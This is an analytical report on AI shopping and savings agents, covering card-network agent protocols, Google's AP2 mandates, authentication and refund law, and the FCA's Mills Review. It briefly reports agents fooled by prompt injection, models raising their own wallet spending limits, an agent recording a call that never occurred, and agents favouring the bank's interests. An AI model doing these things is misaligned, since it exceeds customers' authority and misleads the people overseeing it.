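Mastercard launched Agent Pay, its scheme for payments by customers' own agents, in April 2025. It gives the agent a token, a substitute for the card number. The American Banker opinion article *Banks need to be at the table* explains that Agent Pay ties each agent to a cardholder with the same technology that protects mobile payments. If a thief steals the token, the bank can cancel it without replacing the customer's card.

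The airline also needs to know that its visitor is a legitimate agent. Under Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, the agent digitally signs its request with a private key that only it should hold, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. Visa's *Getting started with Trusted Agent Protocol* describes checking this signature as the merchant's main task.

Agent Pay uses the same method. *Securing agentic commerce*, by Lohe and Allen, explains how it works at Cloudflare, which protects websites and can check the signatures for merchants. Developers register their agents' public keys in a directory run by Visa or Mastercard. Each signed request includes an expiry time and shows whether the agent is browsing or paying. It also contains a number that the agent uses only once, so Cloudflare can reject a copy of an earlier request. VentureBeat's *Visa just launched a protocol to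 secure the AI shopping boom* reports that a Visa-approved agent can also tell the merchant whether the customer already has an account there.

These signatures identify the agent, but they don't show what the customer asked it to buy. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) records that in signed mandates, which state what a customer has authorised an agent to buy or pay. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* defines a checkout mandate for the goods and a payment mandate for the money. Either can be "open", setting conditions such as a maximum price, or "closed", specifying one exact purchase.

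If the airline used all of these methods together, the purchase would go roughly as follows:

| Step | Who signs what | What the card issuer sees |
|---|---|---|
| The customer sets the task on Monday | The customer signs open mandates with her conditions | Usually nothing |
| The agent searches the airline's site | The agent signs its web requests | Nothing |
| The airline offers a seat for £286 | The airline signs the offer | Nothing |
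| The agent accepts on Wednesday | The agent signs closed mandates for that seat and price | Usually nothing |
| The customer's wallet provider checks the payment mandates and releases a token | The wallet provider relies on the earlier signatures | The payment mandate, if the wallet provider or card network shares it |
| The airline checks the checkout mandates and requests payment | The airline relies on the earlier signatures | The amount, the airline, the token and possibly a flag that an agent is involved |
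| The payment goes through | The airline and its payment processor sign receipts | Its own approval of the payment |

If the customer were awake, she could sign the closed mandates herself, and the airline can insist that she do so. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* says that a merchant unsure whether an offer meets the customer's conditions can bring her back to confirm it, and that the card issuer can ask her to authenticate.

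Under AP2, the issuer does little of the checking. The wallet provider, the payment processor and sometimes the card network check the payment mandate, and the merchant checks the checkout mandate. The issuer may therefore see £286 going to an airline without knowing that the customer wanted to go to Lisbon. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) raised the same concern, that a bank may see what an agent spent but not what the shopper authorised.

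AP2 sensibly treats the shopping agent as a possible attacker. Conventional code must check the mandates, and the screen where the customer approves them must not depend on a language model. Each open mandate includes the agent's public key, so another agent can't use it. AP2 also forbids an agent from presenting another open mandate until it receives a rejection for the last one, which should stop it from buying two flights instead of one. But this rule works only if the agent follows it, so a careful wallet provider would also refuse a second payment under the same mandate.

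A signed mandate can be weak evidence that the customer approved a purchase, because AP2 lets the agent's provider sign with its own key in place of the customer. The mandate then proves only that the provider says she approved. If the provider's software misunderstood her, its own record would support the mistake, much as the bank's agent in the £48,000 case recorded a telephone call that never took place. For large purchases, the customer's own device should hold the key.

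Mastercard and Google have since added a shared record of the customer's instructions, described in Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent*. The record links the cardholder's identity, her instructions and the agent's dealings with the merchant, according to PPC Land's *Mastercard and Google's new trust layer could reshape how AI buys*. Each party sees only the details it needs. Mastercard plans to build the record into Agent Pay and says issuers will be able to rely on it as proof of authorisation.

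### When the agent has the customer's password

None of these signatures exist if the customer gives the agent her bank password. The agent logs in as her and can do anything she can, including adding payees and changing her address. If it runs on her phone, the bank also sees her usual device and internet address. Pape reported that Chris Ward, who runs enterprise payments at the US bank Truist, told a conference he had built working agents in about ten minutes and doubted his own bank would notice they weren't him.

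| | Agent with a token and mandates | Agent with the customer's password |
|---|---|---|
| What the bank sees | A payment that it may be able to link to an agent | What looks like the customer |
| What the agent can do | Make purchases within set conditions | Almost anything the customer can do online |
| How to stop it | Cancel the token | Change the password, which also logs out everything else that uses it |
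| Evidence in a dispute | Signed mandates and receipts | A login record that names the customer |

The Financial Data Exchange, an industry body that sets standards for sharing bank data, calls the controlled route the "front door". Its *Recap Agentic AI and Open Finance FDX webinar July 2026* (2026) lists seven new problems, including the choice between the front door and agents that use customers' credentials, and the difference between permission to read an account and permission to act on it. A budgeting agent only needs to read the account, but a customer's password also lets it act on the account.

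If banks tried to block all automated logins, some customers would disguise their agents better and others would lose a useful service. A bank that wants agents to use an official channel has to build one that works at least as well as logging in with the customer's password.

It is hard to tell how many customers use either route. Biometric Update's *Identity sector moves to close trust gap in agentic commerce* reported in June 2026 that, according to Mastercard, banks across Europe had completed live agent payments under controlled conditions. The payments used passkeys, cryptographic keys that the customer unlocks with a fingerprint, face or PIN. These pilots show that the parts of the system can work together, but they do not measure how many people shop this way.

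Charles reports a larger number for cryptocurrency, where agents have made over 138 million transactions through x402, a payment protocol from the company Coinbase. That count doesn't measure how much money moved, and few of the payments are likely to resemble a flight bought with a bank card. Charles also writes, without describing the test, that nine out of ten AI models could raise their own spending limits on wallets from another company, Circle, which would mean the limits offered little protection.

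### Why "under £300 this week" is a difficult instruction

Paying for the flight also raises a legal problem in Europe and the UK. A rule called strong customer authentication requires payers to prove their identity with two independent factors from two of three categories: something the customer knows (such as a password), something she has (such as her phone) and something she is (such as her fingerprint). For online payments, her approval must also be linked to an exact amount and a specific payee, and it becomes invalid if either changes.

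This link protects customers from criminals who alter a payment after approval. But on Monday, the customer doesn't know the price or the airline. She can use her fingerprint to approve "up to £300, to any airline", but that doesn't specify an exact amount or payee. On Wednesday the agent knows both, but she is asleep. If she approves £286 when she wakes at seven, but the fare has risen to £294 in the meantime, she has to approve the payment again.

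There are three main ways to deal with this:

| Route | When the customer authenticates | Can the agent buy at 3 a.m.? | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed mandate | When she sets the conditions | Yes, if the law allows it | The amount and payee are still unknown |
| Approval at checkout | When she sees the final price and airline | Only if she wakes up | The fare may change, and she may approve without reading |
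| Merchant-initiated payment | When she signs an agreement with a merchant | Yes | The merchant must be known beforehand and must start the payment |

The signed mandate is closest to what the customer wants, and it might be lawful today under an exemption for low-risk payments. In the UK, a £286 card payment can qualify only if the payment firm's fraud rate for such payments is no higher than 0.01% (£1 in every £10,000). The firm must also find nothing unusual about the device, location or spending pattern, and a purchase made by software at 3 a.m. may well fail that test.

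Some conditions in a mandate are also hard for a computer to check. It can easily check that £286 is below £300, but checking that a flight is "to Lisbon this week" is harder. AP2's two standard conditions for checkout mandates are a list of allowed merchants and a list of acceptable items, so someone would have to convert the request into a list of particular flights, which might sell out before the agent bought one. AP2 lets developers define new conditions, so the travel industry could add dates and destinations, but no definition will settle whether a flight is "convenient".

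Letting the agent search but requiring the customer to approve each purchase at checkout is the safest choice under current law, and probably the best one for expensive purchases. But the approval step removes much of the agent's benefit when a cheap fare lasts only ten minutes, and customers who get many requests may start approving them without thinking, as payment staff sometimes do.

Merchant-initiated payments are meant for subscriptions and bills. The customer authenticates when she signs up, and the merchant later takes payments without her. This does not suit an agent that compares 40 airlines, because she has no agreement with whichever airline it picks. The agent also starts the purchase for her, whereas the merchant is supposed to start these payments. The agent's provider could avoid both problems by acting as the seller of the flight, like a travel agency. The customer would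 then have an agreement with the provider, which would be responsible for refunds. This would be better for her, because otherwise the provider often has no part in card disputes.

Reform has been slow. Negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states reached a provisional agreement on a new Payment Services Regulation on 27 November 2025, but it has a long transition period, so the current authentication rules still apply. The European Commission drafted the regulation in 2023, before the card networks launched their agent schemes. Its proposal kept the link between authentication and a specific amount and payee. It would also have given customers eight weeks to claim back merchant-initiated payments, as they already can with direct debits.

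The UK has more freedom to change its rules. In its National Payments Vision of November 2024, the government said it wanted the FCA to take over the detailed authentication requirements and focus more on outcomes. Since March 2026, the FCA has let card issuers set their own limits for contactless payments. A similar approach to agents could let a customer authenticate a maximum amount, an expiry date and a type of merchant. The FCA should allow this only if the issuer can see those conditions and reject a payment that breaks them. Otherwise, customers would lose the protection of authenticating an exact amount and payee, and the issuer would have to rely on someone else's assurance that the payment had been checked.

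### What fraud controls look for when software is shopping

Card issuers decide within a second or so whether to approve a payment, and many of their clues come from how people behave. Shopping agents make several of these less useful:

| Old clue | Why it is less useful | Possible replacement |
|---|---|---|
| The customer's usual device and internet address | The agent may run in a data centre, or may share her phone | The agent's registered key and its token |
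| Typing speed and mouse movements | Software can complete a form instantly | Proof that the customer approved this purchase |
| Familiar shops and shopping hours | The agent compares many shops and never sleeps | The conditions in the mandate |
| A burst of rapid purchases | This can be normal for an agent | The number of payments allowed under each mandate |

Automated checkout can stop being a useful sign of fraud once many genuine customers pay through agents. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose an issuer processes a million online payments a day, of which 1,000 are fraudulent, and flagging every automated checkout catches 900 of the frauds. If 1% of genuine payments are also automated, the rule flags 9,990 of them, so about one flagged payment in 12 is fraudulent. If agents make 20% of genuine payments, the rule flags 199,800 of them, and only one flagged payment in 223 is fraudulent.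 The rule still catches the same 900 frauds, but it now flags too many genuine payments for the issuer to act on it.

According to the opinion article *Banks need to be at the table*, issuers can either decline genuine purchases and annoy their customers, or approve payments on weaker evidence and accept more fraud. Better identification of agents should help, but Mastercard acknowledges that credentials can be valid but misaligned with what the customer intended. For example, an approved agent tricked by a prompt injection on a fake shop's website will still sign the payment correctly.

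Some older signs of fraud are still useful, such as a new delivery address or a merchant that opened last week. Issuers can also compare the same agent's purchases across thousands of customers, which gives them a clue they never had with people. If complaints about one agent triple within an hour, the issuer can require approval for all of that agent's payments until someone finds the cause. That works only if the issuer can tell which agent made each payment, so a flag that just says "AI agent" isn't enough.

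At the conference Pape covered, Meena Athinathan of the consulting firm Cognizant said that banks need to confirm four things: who the person is, which agent is acting, whether the agent has permission to act, and whether the customer intended what it did. Signatures and tokens can help a great deal with the first three. The customer's intention is the hardest to confirm, and many disputes will start over it.

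### Who pays when the agent gets it wrong?

If the agent ignores the customer's £300 limit and buys a ticket for £480, her liability in the United States depends on how she paid. Regulation E, which covers debit cards, protects her from unauthorised transfers. If a thief steals her card and she reports it within two business days, she normally loses no more than $50. But the regulation does not treat a transfer as unauthorised if she gave the card or password to the person who made it. The official commentary gives the example of a family member or co-worker who exceeds the authority they were given. The customer is fully liable until she tells the bank that the person may no longer make transfers.

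On the most obvious reading, an agent is like the family member, so the customer would bear the loss. American Banker's *AI agents are going to test the limits of bank compliance*, another opinion article, also warns that banks may not be liable for losses that a customer's authorised agent causes. This reading is arguable because Regulation E refers to a "person", meaning a human being or an organisation, and software is neither. A court might decide that the agent's provider is the person, or that the customer made the payment herself with a tool, but she would probably bear the loss in either case.

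Regulation Z sets a different test for US credit cards. Use of a card is unauthorised only if the user had no actual, implied or apparent authority and the cardholder got no benefit from it. Apparent authority exists when the cardholder's own conduct makes it reasonable to believe that the user may act for her. An agent with a registered key and her card token looks authorised, so a better identification system could weaken her claim that a purchase was unauthorised. She can still dispute a charge on other grounds, such as the merchant's failure to deliver. Regulation E provides no equivalent right for debit card purchases.

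Under UK and EU law, a customer's right to a refund depends on whether she consented to the payment. If she didn't, the bank must normally refund her by the end of the next business day. She may have to pay the first £35 (€50 in the EU), or the whole amount if she was grossly negligent or acted fraudulently. If her bank knew about a £300 limit and still paid £480, she has a strong case that she never consented. Her case is weaker if she shared her password, because the bank can argue that she failed to protect it. But if the bank did not require strong customer authentication, it must generally bear the loss unless she acted fraudulently.

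An older rule may also help her. If a payment goes through a merchant and the customer did not agree to an exact amount, she can claim a refund within eight weeks if the charge was more than she could reasonably have expected. Lawmakers had in mind cases such as hotels and car hire, where the final bill is unknown at the start. An open mandate is similar, and few people would reasonably expect a £480 charge after setting a limit of £300, but this reading remains uncertain until a court or regulator confirms it. The rule would not help if the agent paid £286 for a flight to the wrong city, because that amount is within her limit.

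The UK also requires banks to reimburse consumers who are tricked into sending bank transfers to fraudsters, up to £85,000. This rule would not cover an agent's ordinary mistake. It is less clear whether the rule applies if a fraudster deceives the agent without the customer's knowledge, since it refers to deceiving a consumer. The FCA could settle this by stating that deceiving a consumer's agent counts as deceiving the consumer.

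Card chargebacks are a separate system under the card networks' own rules. They let an issuer reclaim money from a merchant for reasons such as fraud, a wrong amount or goods that never arrived. If the issuer has authenticated the cardholder during an online purchase, fraud losses usually move from the merchant to the issuer. However, if an airline delivers exactly the ticket the agent ordered, the customer may have no grounds for a chargeback because the airline supplied what it agreed to.

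The table gives the likely results for four versions of the Lisbon purchase:

| What happened | US debit card | US credit card | UK or EU card |
|---|---|---|---|
| A thief stole the agent's token | The bank pays most of it if she reports it promptly | The issuer pays all but $50 at most | The bank pays all but £35 or €50 at most |
| The agent spent £480 despite the £300 limit | The customer probably pays | The customer probably pays if the agent appeared authorised | The bank probably pays if it knew the limit; otherwise unclear |
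| The agent paid £286 for the wrong date | The customer | The customer | The customer |
| The airline never issued the ticket | The airline, through a chargeback | The airline, through a dispute or chargeback | The airline, through a chargeback; UK credit card issuers are often liable too |

The third row is the most worrying because the agent's provider made the mistake and pays nothing. Providers usually have no role in card disputes unless they also act as the merchant or wallet provider. The customer could sue, but few people would do that over £286. AP2's mandates would at least show what she had asked for, if they recorded the date. But AP2 leaves disputes to others to handle, so she might still not get her money back, even with good evidence.

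### What each side wants

The banks mainly complain that they carry the risk but lack the information. Issuers approve the payments and answer to the customers, but other companies build the agents and hold the mandates. Ward expects customers' agents to get limited, recorded permissions like those that companies already give their treasury software. He also expects new regulation to follow "a new set of accidents".

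Merchants want agents to identify themselves. Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity in November 2025, alleging that Perplexity's shopping agent entered customers' Amazon accounts while posing as an ordinary browser. Perplexity argued that an agent working for a user should have the same rights as the user. Both companies have a commercial interest. Amazon sells advertising to people who browse its site and has its own shopping assistant. But Amazon has the better argument about disclosure, because a customer's right to use an agent does not imply a right to conceal it.

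Companies that let agents use their services have tended to leave the risk with the customer. The US broker Robinhood keeps agents' money in a separate account with spending limits and an off switch. These are good controls, but Pape reported that Robinhood's terms make the customer responsible for "all risk for orders placed by your AI agent". A US bank could not use such a term to remove rights under Regulation E, because the law does not let consumers waive them.

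Consumer advocates want more protection. The National Consumer Law Center, a US non-profit, has long argued that Regulation E should cover people whom fraudsters trick into making payments, and the same reasoning would apply to people whose agents are tricked. At the panel that PYMNTS covered, an enforcement attorney from New York said AI providers should bear the losses when their software exceeds its instructions.

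US politicians have mostly asked questions so far. In June, the Office of Senator Warner (2026) asked the Treasury to examine who is liable when agents' payments involve fraud or mistakes. The same month, Bank Policy Institute's *AI agents raise new questions around liability and consumer protection* (2026) quoted Representative Bill Foster, who worried about the lack of legal certainty when an agent makes a payment incorrectly.

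The New York attorney's position is the most convincing for mistakes such as the wrong date, because the provider chose the model, tested it and can fix it, whereas the customer can only stop using it. But for the £480 ticket, the wallet provider or merchant should pay if it received a mandate with a £300 limit and failed to check it, because it could have stopped the purchase.

Providers can fairly object that customers might blame the agent for purchases they regret. A clear mandate would show that many of these claims are false. Where the instruction was vague, the provider could have asked the customer to confirm the details before the agent bought anything.

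A small developer might be unable to pay for its agent's mistakes. If a faulty update led an agent to buy 10,000 wrong tickets at £286 each, the bill would be £2.86 million. Banks could refund customers first and then claim the money from the developer, but they would not recover it all if the developer could not pay. Visa and Mastercard already decide which agents to register, so they could require each developer to carry insurance or leave a deposit that grows with the amount its agents spend.

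## The FCA's Mills Review and agents that act for retail customers

An agent can stay within a customer's limits, do what she asked and still leave her worse off. Signed mandates and refund rules help little in such cases, because nobody has exceeded their authority. In the UK, this problem falls under the rules on how firms treat retail customers. The FCA's board asked Sheldon Mills, one of its executive directors, to review how AI might change retail finance by 2030 and beyond, and he published his review on 6 July 2026.

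### From assistance to delegation

The FCA's *AI and the future of retail financial services (The Mills Review)* (2026) drew on 140 written submissions, focus groups and a commissioned survey of more than 5,000 consumers. Mills concluded that people will do less of their financial business themselves in occasional bursts and will leave more of it to software that works continuously.

On Mills's five-level scale of autonomy, a savings tool at the lowest level only explains what a notice account is. At the fourth level, it prepares a transfer for the customer to approve. At the fifth, it moves the money within limits the customer has set and keeps a log they can read. Mills does not expect every service to reach the fifth level.

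Mills makes a good case for letting some agents act for customers. UK savers keep about £300 billion in low-interest accounts, and few people switch. If that money earned another 2.7 percentage points, savers would gain £8.1 billion a year. The actual gain would be smaller, since banks would probably cut their best rates if everybody claimed them. But the people who would gain often lack the time or confidence to shop around.

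In the survey, 20% of respondents said they would probably or definitely use AI that acts on its own within preset goals. International Adviser's *FCA publishes roadmap on how to prepare for next phase* puts that at 11 million UK adults. Most people have never used such a product, so these answers are a weak forecast of demand. The answers on trust are more useful. Among people who already use AI, 75% trust it to explain things clearly, but only 23% trust it to avoid misleading them.

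Mills made seven recommendations to the FCA:

1. Secure and adapt the regulatory perimeter, the boundary between activities that need authorisation and those that don't.
2. Strengthen coordination and oversight across the whole financial system.
3. Monitor the move to autonomous models and adapt the rules.
4. Expand the AI Lab, where firms can test systems with the FCA's help.
5. Put in place the foundations for agents that handle money.
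6. Build AI tools that help supervisors spot patterns across many firms.
7. Develop a public-interest AI service that improves people's ability to manage money.

An annex covers the infrastructure behind the fifth recommendation. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard explains that firms would need to verify the customer's identity, the agent's identity, and the agent's authority to act for the customer. The UK has no definition of an agent's identity, and Mills worries that the market will produce several standards that don't work together. A savings agent that one bank recognises and another rejects could then move a customer's money out of an account and be unable to move it back.

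### What the FCA has done since July

The FCA has taken up most of the review's recommendations without writing new rules. EconoTimes' *UK Regulator Urges AI Providers to Clarify Financial Advice Limits* (2026) reports that Jessica Rusu, the FCA's chief data officer, said on 19 October that the regulator was working six of the seven recommendations into existing projects. The FCA also plans a framework for agents' identity and delegated authority, but has given no deadline.

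The promised collection of good and poor practice came out the same day. According to LawFuel, it covers governance, the Consumer Duty and vulnerable customers. The examples, which include testing results across different groups of customers, create no new requirements.

Personal agents from technology companies have since become the more urgent subject. The FCA belongs to the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF) with the UK's competition, data protection and communications regulators. On 30 October the forum published *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (DRCF, 2026), a statement on how existing law applies to these agents. On 16 November it wrote to ministers (DRCF, 2026), complaining that firms' engagement with regulators had not been "consistently early or open" (quoted in Loosemore, *Latest Agentic Score*, 2026).

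On its November page about agents, the FCA also asks banks to prepare for customers who use them. Albu (2026), in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services*, reports that banks should work out how to recognise an agent, what the customer has consented to, and how customers can get help if something goes wrong. Banks should also consider whether to accept payment instructions from agents at all. The FCA intends to hold an "Agentic Policy Sprint" with firms, policymakers and technology providers. By the end of the month, it was stressing that agents need clear limits to protect consumers, according to O’Hanlon (2026), in *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI*.

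### The duties at stake

Since July 2023, the Consumer Duty has applied to products on sale. It requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers in four areas: products and services, price and value, consumer understanding, and consumer support. Across all four, firms must act in good faith, avoid causing foreseeable harm, and help customers pursue their financial objectives.

Harm is foreseeable if the firm knew about it or could reasonably have been expected to know at the time. A firm does not have to protect customers from every bad result. If a customer understood and accepted a product's ordinary risks, the firm has not broken the rule merely because one of those risks occurred.

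The UK's suitability rules are older and more specific. They apply when a firm recommends an investment to a particular person or manages a portfolio at its own discretion. The firm has to find out what the customer knows about investing, how much she can afford to lose, and what she wants, including how long she wants to hold the investment. Automating the service does not reduce the firm's responsibility for this assessment.

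In execution-only business, a firm only carries out a customer's own order and does not have to assess suitability. The distinction works well when a person picks a fund and a broker buys it, but badly for an agent that has a goal, because the customer gave an instruction but the agent chose the product.

In the United States, Regulation Best Interest has applied since June 2020 to brokers who recommend securities to retail customers. A broker must act in the customer's best interest and may not put its own interests first. Investment advisers have a fiduciary duty, which also covers portfolios they manage without asking the client about each trade. FINRA has long treated a trade that a broker makes without asking the customer as an implied recommendation, so brokers' obligations cover those trades too.

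For investments, then, the law on both sides of the Atlantic already covers firms that act instead of advising. Ordinary cash savings are different.

### Moving £20,000 for an extra £540

Suppose a customer has £20,000 in an account that pays 1.5%. She tells her bank's savings agent to keep the money wherever it earns the most. In May the agent moves it to an account that pays 4.2% but requires 90 days' notice for withdrawals:

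extra interest per year = £20,000 × (0.042 − 0.015) = £540

That same week, a seller accepts her offer on a £200,000 flat. She must pay a 10% deposit in six weeks and had planned to use her savings. She gives notice immediately, but the money will arrive about seven weeks too late. She earns an extra £133 during the notice period, but the seller finds another buyer after she has spent £2,000 on a survey and a solicitor.

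| Duty | Does it cover this move? | How the agent's action fares |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer Duty: foreseeable harm | Yes | Fails if the bank could have seen the purchase coming, and probably also if nobody asked |
| Consumer Duty: customer's objectives | Yes | Fails if the bank knew she was saving for a home |
| Consumer Duty: consumer understanding | Yes | Fails if she learned about the notice period only after the move |
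| Consumer Duty: good faith | Yes | Passes if the agent sought the best account for her, but not if it favoured one that suited the bank |
| UK suitability rules | No, because this is ordinary cash | Would fail, because nobody established how long she could do without the money |
| US best-interest standard | No, because an ordinary bank deposit is not a security | Would fail, because brokers must consider a customer's need for ready cash |

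If the agent had moved the £20,000 into a bond fund, the bank would have had to ask when she needed it. The rules that set out such questions don't apply to a savings account, even though she can lose the flat just as easily with one. The rule that does apply leaves the bank to work out what to ask.

The bank could object that most customers benefit, and it may well be right. Suppose it moves 100,000 customers like her and 3% of them need the money within 90 days. Together the customers earn an extra £13.3 million over that period, but those 3,000 lose £6 million. On average, the move would look like a success, so it matters to test results for separate groups, in this case people about to make a large payment.

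For one customer, the calculation depends on how likely she is to need the money:

highest acceptable chance of needing the money = extra interest during the notice period ÷ cost of not having it

£133 ÷ £2,000 ≈ 0.07

If the chance is above about 7%, the agent should leave the money accessible. That figure leaves out the flat itself, so the true threshold is lower.

The agent could simply have asked, "Will you need any of this money in the next three months?", and she would have answered in a few seconds. It could also have looked for clues in her account, such as a payment to a surveyor or a recent mortgage application, but many people would dislike an agent that searched their transactions for their plans. In Mills's survey, 68% of people worried about misuse of their personal and financial data.

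Asking what other savings she had would also have helped. Someone with another £30,000 in an instant-access account can usually accept a notice period. The agent should also have checked for a good account without a notice period. If an instant-access account paid 3.9%, she would have given up only £60 a year in interest, or about £15 over the 90 days, and could have bought the flat.

Even the £540 depends on facts the agent may not have. A UK taxpayer on the 40% rate can earn £500 of savings interest tax-free. The new account would pay the customer £840 in interest, so at that rate she would owe £136 in tax and her gain would fall to £404. If the old account was a cash ISA, an ordinary withdrawal would also have ended the money's tax-free status.

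The customer may have been able to cancel, since UK rules normally allow 14 days to cancel a new savings account with a variable rate. But if the bank sent the terms to her agent and the agent filed them, she might not have found out until the 14 days were over. A bank that wants its customer to understand a new account should tell her directly, even when her agent opened it.

### When the agent acts instead of suggesting

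The same choice would have done no harm as a suggestion, because the customer would have read "90 days' notice", thought of the flat and declined. People correct advice with facts the adviser never learned, and firms benefit without doing anything. An agent that acts without asking loses that check, so it needs more information than an adviser would.

Consent also comes earlier. When she gave her instruction in, say, March, she had no flat in mind and had never heard of this account. Mills expects consent to become "more continuous and conditional", with customers setting boundaries in advance, but these go out of date as people's lives change. The bank could ask her to renew them every few months, though she would probably approve them without much thought. Asking her just before the money is locked up is likely to get a better answer.

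Mills points out that a customer has less chance to notice poor treatment when an agent acts for her, because she sees less of what happens. She can easily recognise a pushy salesman, but if an agent always chooses the second-best account, its log will still show successful transfers.

### Charles Schwab's automated portfolios

In June 2022 three subsidiaries of Charles Schwab, a large US broker, agreed to pay $187 million to settle an SEC case about automated actions that served the firm's interests. The case concerned Schwab Intelligent Portfolios, a service that invests clients' money automatically. The subsidiaries neither admitted nor denied the SEC's findings.

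The service kept part of each portfolio in cash. Between 2015 and 2018, Schwab told clients that a "disciplined" method determined the amount and that the service charged no advisory fee. The SEC found that Schwab's own analysis showed the cash would leave clients with lower returns at the same risk in most market conditions. Schwab moved the cash to its own bank, lent it out and kept the difference between what it earned and what it paid clients.

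A client who checked each trade would have found nothing suspicious, because Schwab benefited from a setting that applied to every portfolio. The evidence was in the firm's internal documents.

A bank's savings agent could have a similar bias. Banks like notice accounts because international liquidity rules generally don't require them to hold cash against retail deposits that they need not repay within 30 days. A bank could therefore profit from an agent that prefers 90-day accounts, or that has access only to the bank's own products. An investigator could find the cash setting in Schwab's software, but a language model may develop a preference that nobody wrote down, for instance because its instructions describe the bank's own accounts more warmly.

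Testing can still reveal a bias towards the bank. The bank could run the agent on 1,000 invented customers, work out the best available account for each, and compare it with the agent's choice. If the agent's mistakes are unbiased, some should favour the bank and others the customer. If nearly all of them favour the bank, the bank should investigate why.

The case is a limited precedent because it involved fixed software and no court tested it. It also concerned misleading statements, so Schwab might have avoided it by being frank about the cash. Under the Consumer Duty, frankness might not be enough, because customers could still get a poor outcome even if the firm explained it clearly.

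### When nobody regulated runs the agent

Now suppose the savings agent comes from a technology company that the FCA has not authorised. The old bank made a payment that its customer had authorised. The new bank described the notice period clearly, and the agent accepted it. Both banks may have followed the rules, and the company that made the mistake might owe no duty under them.

The Consumer Duty still applies to the banks. The new bank could also ask every applicant to confirm that they can do without the money for 90 days. An agent could tick that box without asking the customer, just as the invoice agent reported a telephone call that never happened, so the bank should send the question to the customer's own phone.

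The technology company may not stay outside the rules for long. The FCA considers general-purpose chatbots to be outside its remit, but thinks tools built to give financial advice probably fall within it. Albu reports that payment services, credit broking and financial advice can all require authorisation, whatever a business calls itself. The company might therefore need authorisation if its agent starts payments from a customer's bank account. It probably would not if the agent recommends an ordinary savings account and leaves the customer to move the money, since the UK does not regulate advice on plain cash deposits.

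Customers cannot be expected to know this. Only 40% of those surveyed correctly answered that they would have no formal route to recourse over investment advice from a general-purpose AI tool. In a separate FCA survey of adults aged 18 to 40 who invested or were thinking about it, 44% of the younger respondents wrongly believed that AI-generated financial information was regulated. Rusu has asked AI providers for clear and consistent disclaimers. These are worth having as a warning to customers that they are unprotected, but they don't provide any protection.

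In *Report issued by the Mills Review*, the law firm A&O Shearman expected the FCA to review the perimeter within three to six months, or by early January 2027 at the latest. Parliament sets the perimeter, so the FCA may conclude that it needs new legislation.

### Consent, vulnerable customers and redress

Firms mostly want to know how the existing duties apply. TheCityUK, which represents the UK's financial and professional services industry, asked Mills for targeted clarification of cases involving unregulated technology providers. Its members disagreed about whether the FCA should publish illustrative scenarios. Consumer groups and FCA focus group participants worried more about what happens to someone who relies on an agent that is wrong.

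An agent that asks for consent to every action saves customers no time, and those who benefit most from automatic switching are the ones who ignore messages from their bank. But a customer's consent to a goal is weak justification for locking up all her savings. The bank could let the agent act alone when the customer can easily undo the result, and require it to ask when she would lose something she has now, such as access to her money. The agent could then move money between two instant-access accounts without approval, but would have to ask before moving it to the notice account.

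Agents could help vulnerable customers but also harm them. Mills thinks agents could help people who find finance confusing get results that now take too much effort. But debt advisers told him they had to correct wrong information that clients had received from general-purpose AI services before seeking advice. Academics and consumer groups also feared that people who rely on AI for long enough will lose the ability to question it. In Mills's survey, 7% of consumers fell into a group with little confidence in using AI and too much trust in its answers.

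According to industry commentary in Retail Banker International, firms should design and test for the most vulnerable customers from the start, but this is not yet standard practice. A low overall failure rate can hide frequent failures among these customers. If 50 of 1,000 test customers are vulnerable and the agent fails 20% of them but only 1% of the others, its overall failure rate is just under 2%. Some people will also refuse to use an agent. In the survey, 24% said nothing would encourage them to use AI for managing money, and they tended to be older and poorer. If a bank offered its best rates only through agents, people who refuse to use one couldn't get those rates.

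The disagreement about redress predates agents. When the FCA designed the Consumer Duty, consumer groups wanted customers to be able to sue firms that broke it. The industry objected, and the FCA decided against giving customers that right. The customer who lost her flat therefore cannot sue her bank for a breach of the Duty itself, but she can complain to the bank and then to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which can order the bank to compensate her.

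The ombudsman is a reasonable option when a bank runs the agent, because it is free to use and could award her the £2,000 and something for the distress. It normally could not help with a complaint against an unregulated technology company. One focus group participant asked about losses caused by an agent, "am I protected or is it, kind of, you signed this secret waiver?" For many third-party agents, the answer is closer to the second. The simplest remedy would be to require any company whose agent moves customers' money to be authorised, which would bring it under the Consumer Duty and the ombudsman. Companies whose tools only explain accounts could be exempt.
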